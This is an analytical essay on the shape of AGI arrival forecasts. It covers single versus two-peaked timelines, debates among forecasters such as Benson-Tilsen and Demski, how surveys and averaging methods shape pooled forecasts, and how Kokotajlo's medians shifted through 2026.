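A bell curve for the late scenario assumes that the breakthrough is more likely around some particular later date than before it, which is the point in dispute. The person who answered jchan on LessWrong thought a breakthrough could come at any time. An invented forecast illustrates this view. At the start of 2027, a forecaster gives a 40% chance that present methods will reach AGI by the end of 2031, spread evenly over the five years. The forecaster assigns the other 60% to a breakthrough that has a 3% chance of arriving each year.

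The early scenario adds 8 points a year through 2031. The breakthrough adds 1.8 points in 2027, 1.5 in 2032 and 1.2 in 2041. Her forecast therefore drops from 9.6 points in 2031 to 1.5 in 2032 and then declines slowly. The breakthrough doesn't create a second peak, because its contribution shrinks slightly each year.

A delay between the idea and the finished system could change this. If every breakthrough took exactly ten years to develop into AGI, and nobody had the idea before 2027, the late scenario would add nothing until 2037, when it would start at 1.8 points a year and decline. The forecast would then have a gap from 2032 to 2036, followed by a second peak. If someone may have had the idea earlier, an idea published in 2022 could mature in 2032, and ideas from 2023 to 2026 would fill the rest of the gap. A new approach that is already maturing could still produce a peak if the forecaster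 can name it and has grounds for estimating how long it needs.

Whole brain simulation is perhaps a better candidate for a dated second peak. It requires scanning a brain finely enough and having computers that can run the simulation, and a forecaster could extrapolate progress in both. If she expected the last requirement to be met in the 2050s, she would have a reason to raise her forecast for that decade. Without such an estimate, as in the reply to jchan, the added probability has no known date, so it spreads across the years and raises the floor.

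### Benson-Tilsen and Demski

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debated these questions with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. Benson-Tilsen understood Demski to give about a 50% chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence arriving by 2029. At another point in the exchange Demski gave 60% by 2030, and he ended at about 30%. He admitted that his forecast depended on whom he had last talked to, with a median decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after conversations with Kokotajlo. His numbers are for superintelligence, AI that can do almost anything better than people, which is a higher bar than AGI.

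Demski argued that AI companies had repeatedly raised the ceiling on what their methods could achieve. The early language models imitated human writing, so at best they could match what people write in large quantities. In 2022 ChatGPT added training on human ratings, which raised the ceiling to what people can recognise as good. In 2024 the first reasoning models raised it again by adding training on problems with checkable answers, since a computer can check answers that no person could have produced. He expected more changes of this size.

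Benson-Tilsen replied that AGI probably requires several ideas about how minds work, which evolution found through an enormous search. He saw no strong evidence that people have most of these ideas. He attributed the recent rise in AI ability largely to distilling a huge stock of human writing. Demski had compared AI progress to water climbing a dam. In Benson-Tilsen's version, the water rose because someone opened another dam upstream, and that dam is now fully open. He also thought people had concluded from chatbots' fluency that machines are more intelligent than anyone expected, but had missed that fluent conversation takes less general intelligence than anyone expected.

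Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed on much of the evidence. Both thought that the models of mid-2025 did badly on unfamiliar problems and needed far more data than a person does. Demski suspected that these faults could be fixed. He cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained models on roughly as much language as a person learns from and matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen answered that current models do much better than that. Demski thought the result mattered because he had once believed even GPT-2's level was impossible with so little data, and because the researchers had small budgets.

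Mateusz Bagiński, who had attended a live debate between the two, compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole. He argued that Demski could suggest a fix for every weakness anyone named, but something was generating the weaknesses, so more would appear. Demski answered that researchers can try again when they fail to fix a weakness. They also don't need to fix them all, because AI that is good enough at programming and research could take over the work. Bagiński pointed out in the comments that researchers might well succeed eventually with unlimited attempts, but the disputed claim was a 60% chance by 2030.

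They disagreed most about how much AI could speed up the search for new ideas. Benson-Tilsen doubted it would more than double the speed of the research that matters, because most scientists never have a deep enough idea, however much spare time they get. He gave less than a 4% chance that the kind of work AI companies were doing would lead to AGI by 2030. Demski thought AI research had a huge backlog of untried ideas. A professor's design for a thinking machine might take generations of students 30 years to build, and if AI cut that to a few weeks, researchers could try all the ideas and learn quickly from the failures.

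Demski lowered his estimate when he went through the next few years step by step. Major changes in training had arrived roughly every two years, so he could count on only one or two more before AI assistants began to speed up research significantly, and he wasn't sure that would be enough. He had already said that if nothing changed by July 2030 except the size of training runs, he would put the chance of superintelligence at no more than 10%. Most of his early peak therefore depended on new methods arriving in time, which is a much less definite basis for a forecast than scaling up a known method.

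### The smearing objection

Demski divided his forecast into a shorter and a longer scenario. He expected the yearly chance of superintelligence to plummet if it hadn't arrived by 2030, because investment in computers couldn't keep growing at its present rate and failure by then would also be evidence against deep learning itself. Benson-Tilsen asked why AGI should need either thirty times more compute or several more decades, with nothing in between, when it might need anywhere from a little to a lot more work on algorithms. Demski replied that the supply of money and talent would fall suddenly, but his estimate of how much compute AGI needs would change more gradually.

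Benson-Tilsen developed the objection in reply to a commenter who had described his own forecast as bimodal. He accepted that the yearly chance of AGI could be unusually high now, since researchers might have just discovered something they were still exploring, or might be increasing their resources quickly. He also accepted that the chance could decline as years passed without AGI, but he could not see why the decline should be sharp. Resources might take longer than expected to build up or to reach the right problems. New ideas might take longer to put into practice, and might lead to further ideas, each with its own smaller run of improvements. These delays would extend the early scenario well past its supposed end.

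Benson-Tilsen wrote that a forecaster could reasonably expect two peaks only if she had a specific method she thought should work, and its failure would mean that nothing like it would work either. He said many people had told him they had a picture like that for AGI, but that they couldn't defend it when he questioned them.

The invented forecast with a 3% floor shows how much the objection matters. Suppose everything in the early scenario may run late, with a memoryless delay that averages four years.

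| Yearly chance | 2031 | 2032 | 2036 | 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods work by the end of 2031 or never | 16% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Same, with delays averaging four years | 9% | 9% | 6% | 4% |

The sharp drop in the forecast becomes a gradual decline that lasts more than ten years. Reaching a year such as 2032 without AGI is then only modest evidence that present methods have failed, because they may still produce it later.

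Demski's own account of progress supports the objection. If major changes in training come every two years and superintelligence might need one, two, three or four of them, the forecast has no reason to change sharply at the end of 2030. A forecaster who thinks two would be enough should also take seriously that it might take three, which would mean 2032. Only funding gives his forecast a sharp change around 2030, and the evidence on chips and spending points to a slowdown over several years.

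The reader who had called his forecast bimodal replied that one could ask how likely it was that AGI was two insights away, rather than one or many. Benson-Tilsen denied that anyone could tell, though he added that for this reason he couldn't be too confident himself. The reader then suggested that one of the last few insights might be software that generates moving three-dimensional scenes, which he compared to the human ability to replay and imagine events. Benson-Tilsen thought this was like fitting a hand-made part to a machine whose power comes from elsewhere. He suspected that in people, the ability to imagine scenes grows out of something more general.

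The other reply was an analogy with human evolution. The reader believed that natural selection favoured walking upright more strongly in the warm periods between ice ages, because an upright body catches less sun. Several warm periods could pass without producing a human, though with different luck one of them might have. The present boom, with its money, hardware and talent, may be such a period for AI. It may carry some line of research to AGI, or it may be "Just Another Interglacial Period" and end without it.

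The analogy is a fair argument that the yearly chance of AGI comes in bursts, and it gives a reason to expect a lower chance after the boom than during it. But it doesn't show when the next warm period will start. A forecaster who doesn't know that has to spread the possible start over many years, which gives her forecast a floor again. The reader said that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2030, he would think several steps remained, but that this wouldn't push his median as far as 2075.

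### Ideas found one after another

Benson-Tilsen's own forecast has hardly any early peak. In an earlier essay he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance in the following 10 to 15 years and another 40% to 45% in the 45 years or so after that, with a median around 2075 and a long tail. In the exchange with Demski he put the chance by the end of 2030 at about 0.5% or 1%. The midpoints of his earlier ranges give a density of about half a percentage point a year in the first period and nearly a full point in the second. The chance of AGI in a given year, if it hasn't yet arrived, rises from about 0.5% to 1.3%. He gave the later period more probability because he thought some ideas were still missing, but possibly only a few.

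If he were to build a model, he wrote, he might start with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the time needed to complete several steps in sequence when each step has the same constant chance of being finished at any moment. For k steps that take m years each on average, the density after t years is

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/m) / (m^k × (k−1)!)

With one step, this is the exponential distribution. With more steps, the yearly chance starts at zero because the steps must be finished in order. It then climbs towards 1/m, the chance when only one step is left. The density peaks after (k − 1) × m years. If AGI needs three ideas and each takes eight years on average, the most likely date is 16 years away and the mean wait is 24 years.

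So the late scenario can have a peak if AGI needs a sequence of ideas, but not if it needs only a single breakthrough. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, which is why Benson-Tilsen wanted a mixture with different numbers of steps. The next table keeps the 40% chance that present methods reach AGI by the end of 2031 and changes only the other 60%. In it, each missing idea takes eight years on average, and the figures are densities in percentage points a year.

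| Ideas missing if present methods fail | Start of 2031 | Start of 2032 | Start of 2037 | Start of 2043 | Start of 2051 | Start of 2067 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 12.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| One to five, equally likely | 9.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Three to five, equally likely | 8.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The middle row is almost flat for fifteen years and never rises. If AGI is equally likely to need any number of ideas from one to five, then each of the first five ideas is equally likely to be the last one needed. Ideas arrive at a steady average rate, so the probability of AGI per year is steady too, until researchers have probably found all five. The peaks of the separate Erlang curves therefore don't show up as separate peaks in the combined forecast.

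Only the bottom row, where the forecaster gives 40% to no idea being missing, 60% to three or more, and nothing to one or two, has a second peak, around 2050. If two, three, four and five missing ideas are equally likely, the density still rises from 0.9 points at the start of 2032 to 1.5 in the mid-2040s. But the late scenario's density can rise only if she thinks some number of missing ideas is more likely than the number just below it, such as two being more likely than one. This puts the reader's question about insights into numbers, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify such a judgment. Someone who believes that present methods may need no new ideas should surely find it quite possible that they need just one.

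The forecast can change a lot even without a second peak. In the middle row, the median starts at late 2033 and moves to mid-2050 if AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2032. If the smearing objection is right, the early scenario has a longer tail, which makes this shift smaller but doesn't remove it.

Benson-Tilsen would also have adjusted the mixture's timescale according to how many people do original research on AI. If their number and output both doubled, each step would take half as long. He had no idea how many such researchers there would be in 15 years, and thought this was largely a question about society. A rise in their number could create a second peak, for example if a large public programme of basic research started at a known date. A forecaster would need some evidence of such a programme before adding a peak for it.

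### After a fizzle

The quiet period between the peaks also depends on how likely AGI is soon after progress stalls. In another LessWrong discussion, Cole Wyeth, who wrote several of the comments on the exchange, argued that the success of language models is the only reason anyone expects AGI very soon. If those models stop improving, he saw no compelling reason to expect a much better approach within five or ten years. He noted that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's central algorithm, if there is one.

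Another participant gave AGI about a 20% chance over the next decade if progress fizzles, or about 2.2% a year, depending on the kind of fizzle. His main reason was the falling price of compute. A training run of 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 at the time, and he expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. Many groups could then experiment at that scale, with methods unlike today's or with new ones built on top of language models. Wyeth asked why the relevant amount of compute should be one lifetime's worth and not something closer to that of all evolution. The other participant put some weight on both, but less on evolution because it seems inefficient. By the end they weren't sure that they disagreed.

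The 20% is one person's judgement, but the argument behind it is a reason to doubt a gap between the peaks. On these figures, brain-scale experiments are already affordable and will be cheaper in the early and mid-2030s, when a two-peak forecast gives AGI a lower chance of arriving. The commenter Noosphere89 used the same argument to expect AGI in the 2030s even if language models plateau. He thought they lacked little besides long-term memory and the ability to keep learning after training. Benson-Tilsen objected that people keep announcing a single missing ingredient without showing that it is the last one. Even so, a forecaster who gives Noosphere89's view some weight has to put a corresponding share of the probability soon after the early peak.

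### Evidence from 2026

A forecaster can use the odds rule for mixtures to revise the weights of the two scenarios, given evidence about whether present methods suffice. Rising benchmark scores are weak evidence because they were likely under both scenarios. Epoch AI's index has kept climbing, but Benson-Tilsen had expected benchmarks to keep rising. He also wrote that he wouldn't be very surprised if self-driving cars worked soon, or if AI replaced people in jobs such as managing vending machines.

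AI systems have also solved open mathematical problems. One commenter returned to ask Benson-Tilsen whether this had changed his mind, citing problems 205 and 1051 in the collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He answered that it had changed very little, though he hadn't examined the results. He considered proving something new too broad a category, like "programming" when it covers both adjusting a web page and inventing an algorithm. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began to take new concepts from an AI's reasoning and use them in their own theories.

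In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. So many results make it less plausible that the earlier ones were lucky finds in neglected areas. They don't settle the question of concepts, which depends on what mathematicians do with the manuscripts over the next few years. Demski had worried during the exchange that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't yet do. Benson-Tilsen partly protected himself against that charge by listing in advance three things he thought language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: produce many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the day with 300 times less training data. But he weakened the first prediction by saying that even interesting new concepts might need little general intelligence.

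Wyeth named a clearer test. He doubted that models had agency, the ability to pursue a goal through a long series of actions, and in mid-2025 he could cite models that ran a vending machine business badly and got stuck in Pokémon. He said that competent agents would persuade him of short timelines "at 75% +", and agreed that time horizons beyond 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind. METR's measurements reached that range in 2026, when it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and one can dispute how realistic those tasks are. This is still the strongest of these results, because a sceptic had said beforehand what would change his mind.

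How far such a result should move a forecaster depends on her starting probability. Suppose the result is 2.3 times as likely if present methods will reach AGI by 2030 as if they won't. Demski's 30% would rise to 50%, while someone who started at 1%, the higher of Benson-Tilsen's two figures for 2030, would rise to only about 2%. To reach even odds from 1%, that person would need evidence for which the ratio was 99 instead of 2.3, and no single result of 2026 is nearly that strong.

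Early failures of a new training method are hard to interpret. One commenter on the exchange noted that training models to use tools and act on their own had only begun to work in late 2024. He expected the 2026 models to give a first reasonable glimpse of what the method could do. By 2027, he thought, developers would have had time to fix the early faults, so the remaining weaknesses would show the method's limits.

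## The shapes of published forecasts, and peaks made by averaging them

Few published forecasts of AGI have two peaks, even when the forecaster has two scenarios in mind. In his essay for Forethought, Ord compared forecasts by individuals, users of a forecasting website and thousands of AI researchers. Most had one early peak and a long tail to the right. His own forecast, which uses the takeover threshold described earlier, has the same shape. Its median is 2038, and its 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives about a one in five chance of arrival within the next five years. In an August 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he kept the median at 2038 but said he couldn't rule out arrival within the next nine months.

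Some published curves are only illustrations. Ben Todd of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours drew one, and Patel reused it because it roughly matched his own uncertainty, so its fine detail is poor evidence of what Patel expects after 2030.

### Three experts in 2023

In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, three people forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of that time. Each had spent hundreds of hours on the question. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, had a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch 40. According to the introduction, their graphs are very rough, especially at the early and late ends. Ord notes that all three curves have the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlap a good deal.

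Kokotajlo and Cotra both based their forecasts on how much compute AGI needs and when developers will have that much. Kokotajlo thought AGI would more likely than not arrive before a chip shortage slowed the growth of compute. Cotra thought it would more likely arrive after growth had slowed, so her forecast was spread over more years.

Erdil built his forecast from two scenarios. He gave a 50% chance that a compute-based model captured most of what mattered, in which case he would more or less agree with Cotra. Otherwise he saw no clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Suppose 80% of a forecast like Cotra's falls within the 40 years before Erdil's median. The first scenario then supplies 40 of the 50 percentage points before the median, and the second supplies only 10. The second scenario's other 40 points must lie more than 40 years away, spread over so much time that they form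 a tail rather than a peak.

### Metaculus, the researchers and the expert panel

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts. Its AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), had 1,741 forecasters in August 2025 and a median of July 2032. A quarter of the probability came before late November 2027 and a quarter after December 2041, so the upper quartile was about twice as far from the median as the lower one.

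Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, gives part of the definition. A single system must reliably pass a two-hour conversation test, using text, images and audio, in which judges try to tell it from a human. It must also meet several other criteria. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition for requiring robotics, which may come later than AI that can do remote work, and for not requiring long independent projects or new scientific insights. It suggests that people who forecast AGI on Metaculus are unusually keen on AI.

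For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Some forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both forecasts were for when this became feasible, whether or not the machines were adopted. The two milestones sound almost identical, but the combined medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues suspect that much of the gap comes from the wording.

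The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in April and May 2026. Besides the requirements described earlier, its definition of AGI requires the system to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Conditional on that agreement, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

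Multiplying the experts' dated probabilities by 80% puts the overall median in the late 2050s. This reconstruction is rough, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) published separate forecasts from eight members. They defined AGI as a system that could pass a conversation test against someone in the top 5% for knowledge who could consult experts. On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

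The table uses these figures to show the shape of each forecast. Each cell gives the average probability of arrival per year, in percentage points, from the previous cell's date (or the survey date, for the first cell) to the date shown. The fourth row comes from Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the researcher survey for AI Impacts.

| Forecast | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
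| Metaculus, August 2025 | 11, to late 2027 | 5.4, to mid-2032 | 2.7, to late 2041 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 4, to 2030 | 1.6, to 2050 | 0.4, to 2100 |
| Researchers, tasks only, average | 2.5, to 2031 | 1.9, to 2047 | 0.5, to 2110 |
| Researchers, tasks and occupations, median | 0.8, to 2048 | 1.2, to 2073 | 1.0, to 2103 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 1.5, to 2039 | 1.8, to 2050 | 1.3, to 2065 |

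The first three rows fit Ord's description. The last two have a low, broad hump in the middle of the century or later, so the early peak is less common than his examples suggest. The third and fourth rows come from the same survey. When Adamczewski gave tasks and occupations equal weight and used the median respondent instead of the average, the most likely period moved from the 2020s to after 2048.

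No row rises again after falling. But averages over ten or twenty years could easily hide a dip, and the methods behind several of these forecasts would have removed one.

### How a questionnaire hides a second peak

Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance at three fixed times, which for tasks were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. They then fitted a two-parameter gamma curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. A gamma curve either rises to one peak and then falls, or falls from the start, so no respondent's curve could have two peaks.

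The hypothetical forecaster described earlier gives 60% to 2027–2031, 40% to 2040–2059 and nothing to the years between. At the start of 2027, her three dates would be late 2027, early 2031 and the start of 2055. The gamma curve that best fits these dates, using squared errors in probability as the survey did, falls steadily from 2027. It gives about 30% of its probability to 2032–2039, years to which she gave none.

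AI Impacts criticises the gamma curve for a related reason. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through all three points, and it sometimes matches two but misses the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the curve fitted to their answers put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves that match all three points exactly, and the combined forecast hardly changed. But those curves are smooth by design, so they wouldn't reveal her gap either. Researchers would have to ask about the years in the middle to find it.

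Any other family of single-peaked curves has the same limitation. In *What’s a good probability distribution family*, an online discussion of which curve suits AGI dates, people suggested the lognormal, the Erlang and the log-logistic, all of which have at most one peak. One person suggested a mixture of lognormals, which can have several. Another guessed that the best possible forecast, built from hardware, economics and algorithms, would score only one or two bits better than a simple curve. Scoring one bit better means giving twice as much probability to the correct date. That loss may be tolerable to someone who only wants a good score, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what to expect if the early years pass without AGI.

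Metaculus does allow several peaks. A forecaster starts with one bell-shaped curve, which she adjusts with a slider, but according to the site's guide she can add up to four curves and choose their weights. The limit was five when the option was announced in Metaculus' *New feature*, which explained that the most likely values sometimes lie at opposite ends of the range. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site adds a small constant to every density, which stops a single surprise from producing an extreme score. The forecaster therefore can't reduce the probability between two peaks to zero.

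### How averaging creates peaks

Pooling several people's forecasts can create peaks that none of the individual forecasts had. Suppose that in 2020 two forecasters each drew a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, one centred on the start of 2029 and the other on the start of 2045. Someone who wants a single forecast could combine the two curves in at least three ways.

She could average their probabilities for each date, which gives a mixture of the two curves. She could instead average their quantiles, the dates by which each forecaster reaches a given probability. Their medians are 2029 and 2045, so the combined median is 2037, and the other quantiles shift in the same way. Or she could multiply their densities at each date and rescale the result to total 100%. The exponents of the two bell curves then add, and since

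(t − 2029)² + (t − 2045)² = 2(t − 2037)² + 128

the result is another bell curve, centred on 2037, with a standard deviation of 3/√2, or about 2.1 years. The table gives densities in percentage points a year at the start of each year. The last column is the new median if AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2037.

| Forecast | 2029 | 2033 | 2037 | 2041 | 2045 | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
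| First forecaster | 13.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Autumn 2037 |
| Second forecaster | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 13.3 | 2045 |
| Average of probabilities | 6.6 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 2045 |
| Average of quantiles | 0.4 | 5.5 | 13.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 2039 |
| Product of densities | 0.0 | 3.2 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 | Summer 2038 |

All three pools start with a median of 2037. The average of probabilities has two peaks with almost no probability between them, while the other two pools have their only peak in 2037, even though each forecaster gives that year a probability of about 0.4%. If 2037 begins without AGI, the average of probabilities implies another eight years of waiting, and the other two pools imply two years or less.

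Averaging probabilities makes sense when forecasters hold rival theories and nobody knows which is right. If one forecaster believes present methods will soon produce AGI and another believes they are a dead end, neither theory makes a compromise date like 2037 likely. The two peaks then represent disagreement between the forecasters, not any one forecaster's belief that AGI will be likely, then unlikely, then likely again.

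Averaging quantiles works well when people are estimating the same thing in the same way and their errors may cancel out. Two engineers who agree on how much compute AGI needs but disagree about how fast factories can produce chips might reasonably average their forecasts this way. Extreme answers can distort the average, though. In the researcher survey, the mean answer for how many years it would take for full automation of occupations to become 10% likely was about 508,000, as AI Impacts reports, while the median was 40.

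An average of quantiles also depends on the order of updating and averaging. If the forecasters first update on AGI's absence at the start of 2037 and the pooler then averages their new medians, she gets the spring of 2041 instead of 2039. Averaging probabilities gives the same result in either order if she also revises the forecasters' weights by the odds rule for mixtures. By 2037 the first forecaster's weight has dropped from 50% to 0.4%, because he had given only a 0.4% chance of reaching that year without AGI. Repeated surveys that weight everyone equally omit this correction.

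Multiplying densities is right if the forecasters have independent evidence about a single date and had no reason to favour any date beforehand. Two independent measurements of a distance combine this way, and the result is more precise than either. But AGI forecasters mostly read the same papers and watch the same AI systems, so multiplying counts their shared evidence twice. Taking the square root of the product before rescaling gives a less extreme result, which in this example matches the curve from averaging quantiles. Before rescaling, the area under the product itself is about 1,200 times smaller than it would be if the two curves had the same centre. Rescaling hides this conflict between the forecasts, which suggests that at least one forecaster's theory or stated uncertainty is wrong.

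Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which for two forecasts is the square root of the product of their odds. It gives more influence to extreme probabilities than an ordinary average does. In an example from AI Impacts, one forecast stays at 10% while the other drops from 1% to 0.1%. The ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to about 5%, but the geometric mean falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. If the pooler applied this method to the two forecasters' chances of AGI by each date, she would get an even sharper peak in 2037, at about 25 points a year. AI Impacts couldn't use the method on the unadjusted survey data because so many individual curves reached practically 0% or 100%.

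Samotsvety's members broadly agreed, so the choice of averaging method hardly affected most of their results. The average of their probabilities of AGI by 2050 is 63%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives the same figure. The late dates are less reliable. The group's average date for a 90% chance of AGI is 2164, but that leaves out two members whose forecasts never reached 90% because they thought another catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving.

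### Medians and clusters of opinion

The median is less sensitive to extreme answers than the average, but it can erase a minority's peak. Suppose three people hold the 2029 forecast and two hold the 2045 one. The average of their probabilities has two peaks, with 60% of the probability around the first. Taking the median of their five cumulative probabilities at each date instead gives exactly the 2029 curve. If one of the three switches to the 2045 forecast, the median becomes exactly the 2045 curve. With hundreds of forecasters and many intermediate views, one person's switch would move the median much less. AI Impacts prefers the median for the researcher survey, though with very low confidence that it is an improvement. Metaculus also bases its community prediction on a median, with more weight on recent forecasts.

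*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, took the median of the numbers describing the respondents' curves and drew the combined forecast from those medians. If the individual curves come from a family of single-peaked curves, the combined curve also has a single peak, however much the respondents disagree.

Averaging the forecasts of a divided group doesn't always produce two peaks. For full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100, AI Impacts found many respondents with probabilities near zero and many others near 100%. These respondents disagree about whether automation will happen by a given date, but the confident group may expect it at any time in the preceding decades, and the doubters at any time in the following centuries, so the average of their forecasts can still have a single peak.

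Whether averaging produces two peaks depends on how large the disagreement is relative to each person's own uncertainty. In the example with two forecasters, the variance of the averaged forecast is 3² + 8², or 73, and 88% of it comes from disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement and individual uncertainty each made up about half of the variation in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If two equal camps with identical bell curves had that split, their centres would be two standard deviations apart, which is the threshold for two peaks, and their average would have a flat top with no dip. The finding covers all the panel's questions, not just AGI, and real experts don't form two neat camps. Still, it suggests that ordinary expert disagreement isn't large enough to produce a deep dip.

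### Ord's mixture of three experts

Ord suggests that one could do a lot worse than a mixture of Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's views, which is an average of their probabilities. His reason fits that method. He argues that when informed people keep disagreeing, nobody should be nearly certain that a particular expert is wrong, because some of the people one disagrees with often turn out to see more clearly.

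A mixture of the three experts' broad forecasts, with medians of 4, 13 and 40 years, has one early peak, to which Kokotajlo contributes most, and a long tail, which comes mainly from Erdil. It would have three peaks only if each expert were much more confident. If all three forecasts are lognormal with the same relative width, a second peak appears only when Kokotajlo's 80% interval is narrower than about 2.4 to 6.8 years, with the others narrowed in proportion. His early 2026 interval was far wider than that, and Ord notes that every forecast in a 2023 summary by Epoch AI had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

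The choice of method still affects the dates. Averaging the three medians gives 19 years, or 2042. In the lognormal version, the equal mixture has a median of about 13 years, or 2036, because how far Erdil's very late dates fall beyond the median doesn't affect it.

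## How forecasters' dates have moved as years passed without AGI

In his essay for Forethought, Ord breaks down Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast by presidential term. The table uses that breakdown to show how Kokotajlo's median would move if the only news were that AGI had not arrived.

| No AGI by January | Probability left | Median date | Median wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | December 2030 | 4.9 |
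| 2029 | 72% | Spring 2033 | 4.3 |
| 2033 | 37% | Early 2040s | About 9 |
| 2037 | 24% | Late 2040s or later | About 12 or more |

In January 2029, 72 points remain, and half of that is 36. The next term holds 35, so the median falls one point into the following term, just past January 2033. In January 2033, 37 points remain, and half of that is 18.5. The next term holds only 13, so the median falls after January 2037.

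These dates assume that probability is spread evenly within each term and between 2037 and 2050. The rounding of Ord's shares to whole percentages could shift the 2033 date by about two months either way. The last two dates are much rougher. Kokotajlo's curve probably slopes downward over those years, which would make them earlier, but he may put well over 10% of his probability beyond 2050, which would make them later.

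A reader asked the AI Futures Project how much the uncertainty about its dates should shrink after another year of data. The project replied that the uncertainty should normally shrink, but could grow if AGI came to look further away. Compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly in later years, so the same probability is spread over more years.

Between 2026 and 2029, the passing of time without AGI should by itself move Kokotajlo's median later by an average of about ten months per year. The shift should be smaller in 2026, because he gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving that year. His actual revisions have been much larger, and some have moved his median earlier.

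### Kokotajlo's medians since 2022

The AI Futures Project has collected his medians back to 2018, but the earliest are partly guesswork. It infers a 2018 median of about 2070 from his Metaculus forecast of a 30% chance that machines would match people by 2040. In November 2020 he gave an even chance of reaching a "point of no return" by 2030, but that point might not coincide with AGI. The later figures are more comparable, though one was for the automation of remote jobs. Where he gave only a year, the table follows the project in using the middle of that year.

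| Forecast made | Median | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 2029 | About 7 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3.4 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 3.2 |

His median stayed at 2027 for two years, though going that long without AGI should have pushed it later. Either encouraging evidence offset this, or the median moved later by a few months and still fell in 2027.

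His forecast moved about three and a half years later during 2025. A year passing without AGI accounts for at most one of those years, unless he had thought AGI more likely to arrive in 2025 than in 2027. In February he said he was convinced by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument for adding time to cover the gap between mastering benchmarks and doing real work. He suspected that events had made him readier to accept the argument, though it wasn't itself new evidence. One such event was the slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large stock of text. In August he moved his forecast again after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. By November he thought progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

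Lifland's record shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards why a forecast moved. His median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035 by November. He has forgotten exactly why he moved it twice in 2024, though he thinks the second move came partly from spending time around people with earlier dates. The median rose in July 2025 partly because the group had corrected its forecasting model.

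The AI Futures Project was more explicit about its reasons in April 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his AGI median about 18 months earlier. It explained the change using a lesser milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. His median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had new results from three models and had switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon measure, on which progress looked faster. Partly for that reason, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

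He also shortened the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This threefold reduction removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. So roughly a third of the move came from a changed opinion about what the milestone requires. This estimate is approximate because doublings speed up in the group's model.

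In August the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate the automated coder's date. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, estimated that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. That gives

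months remaining = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

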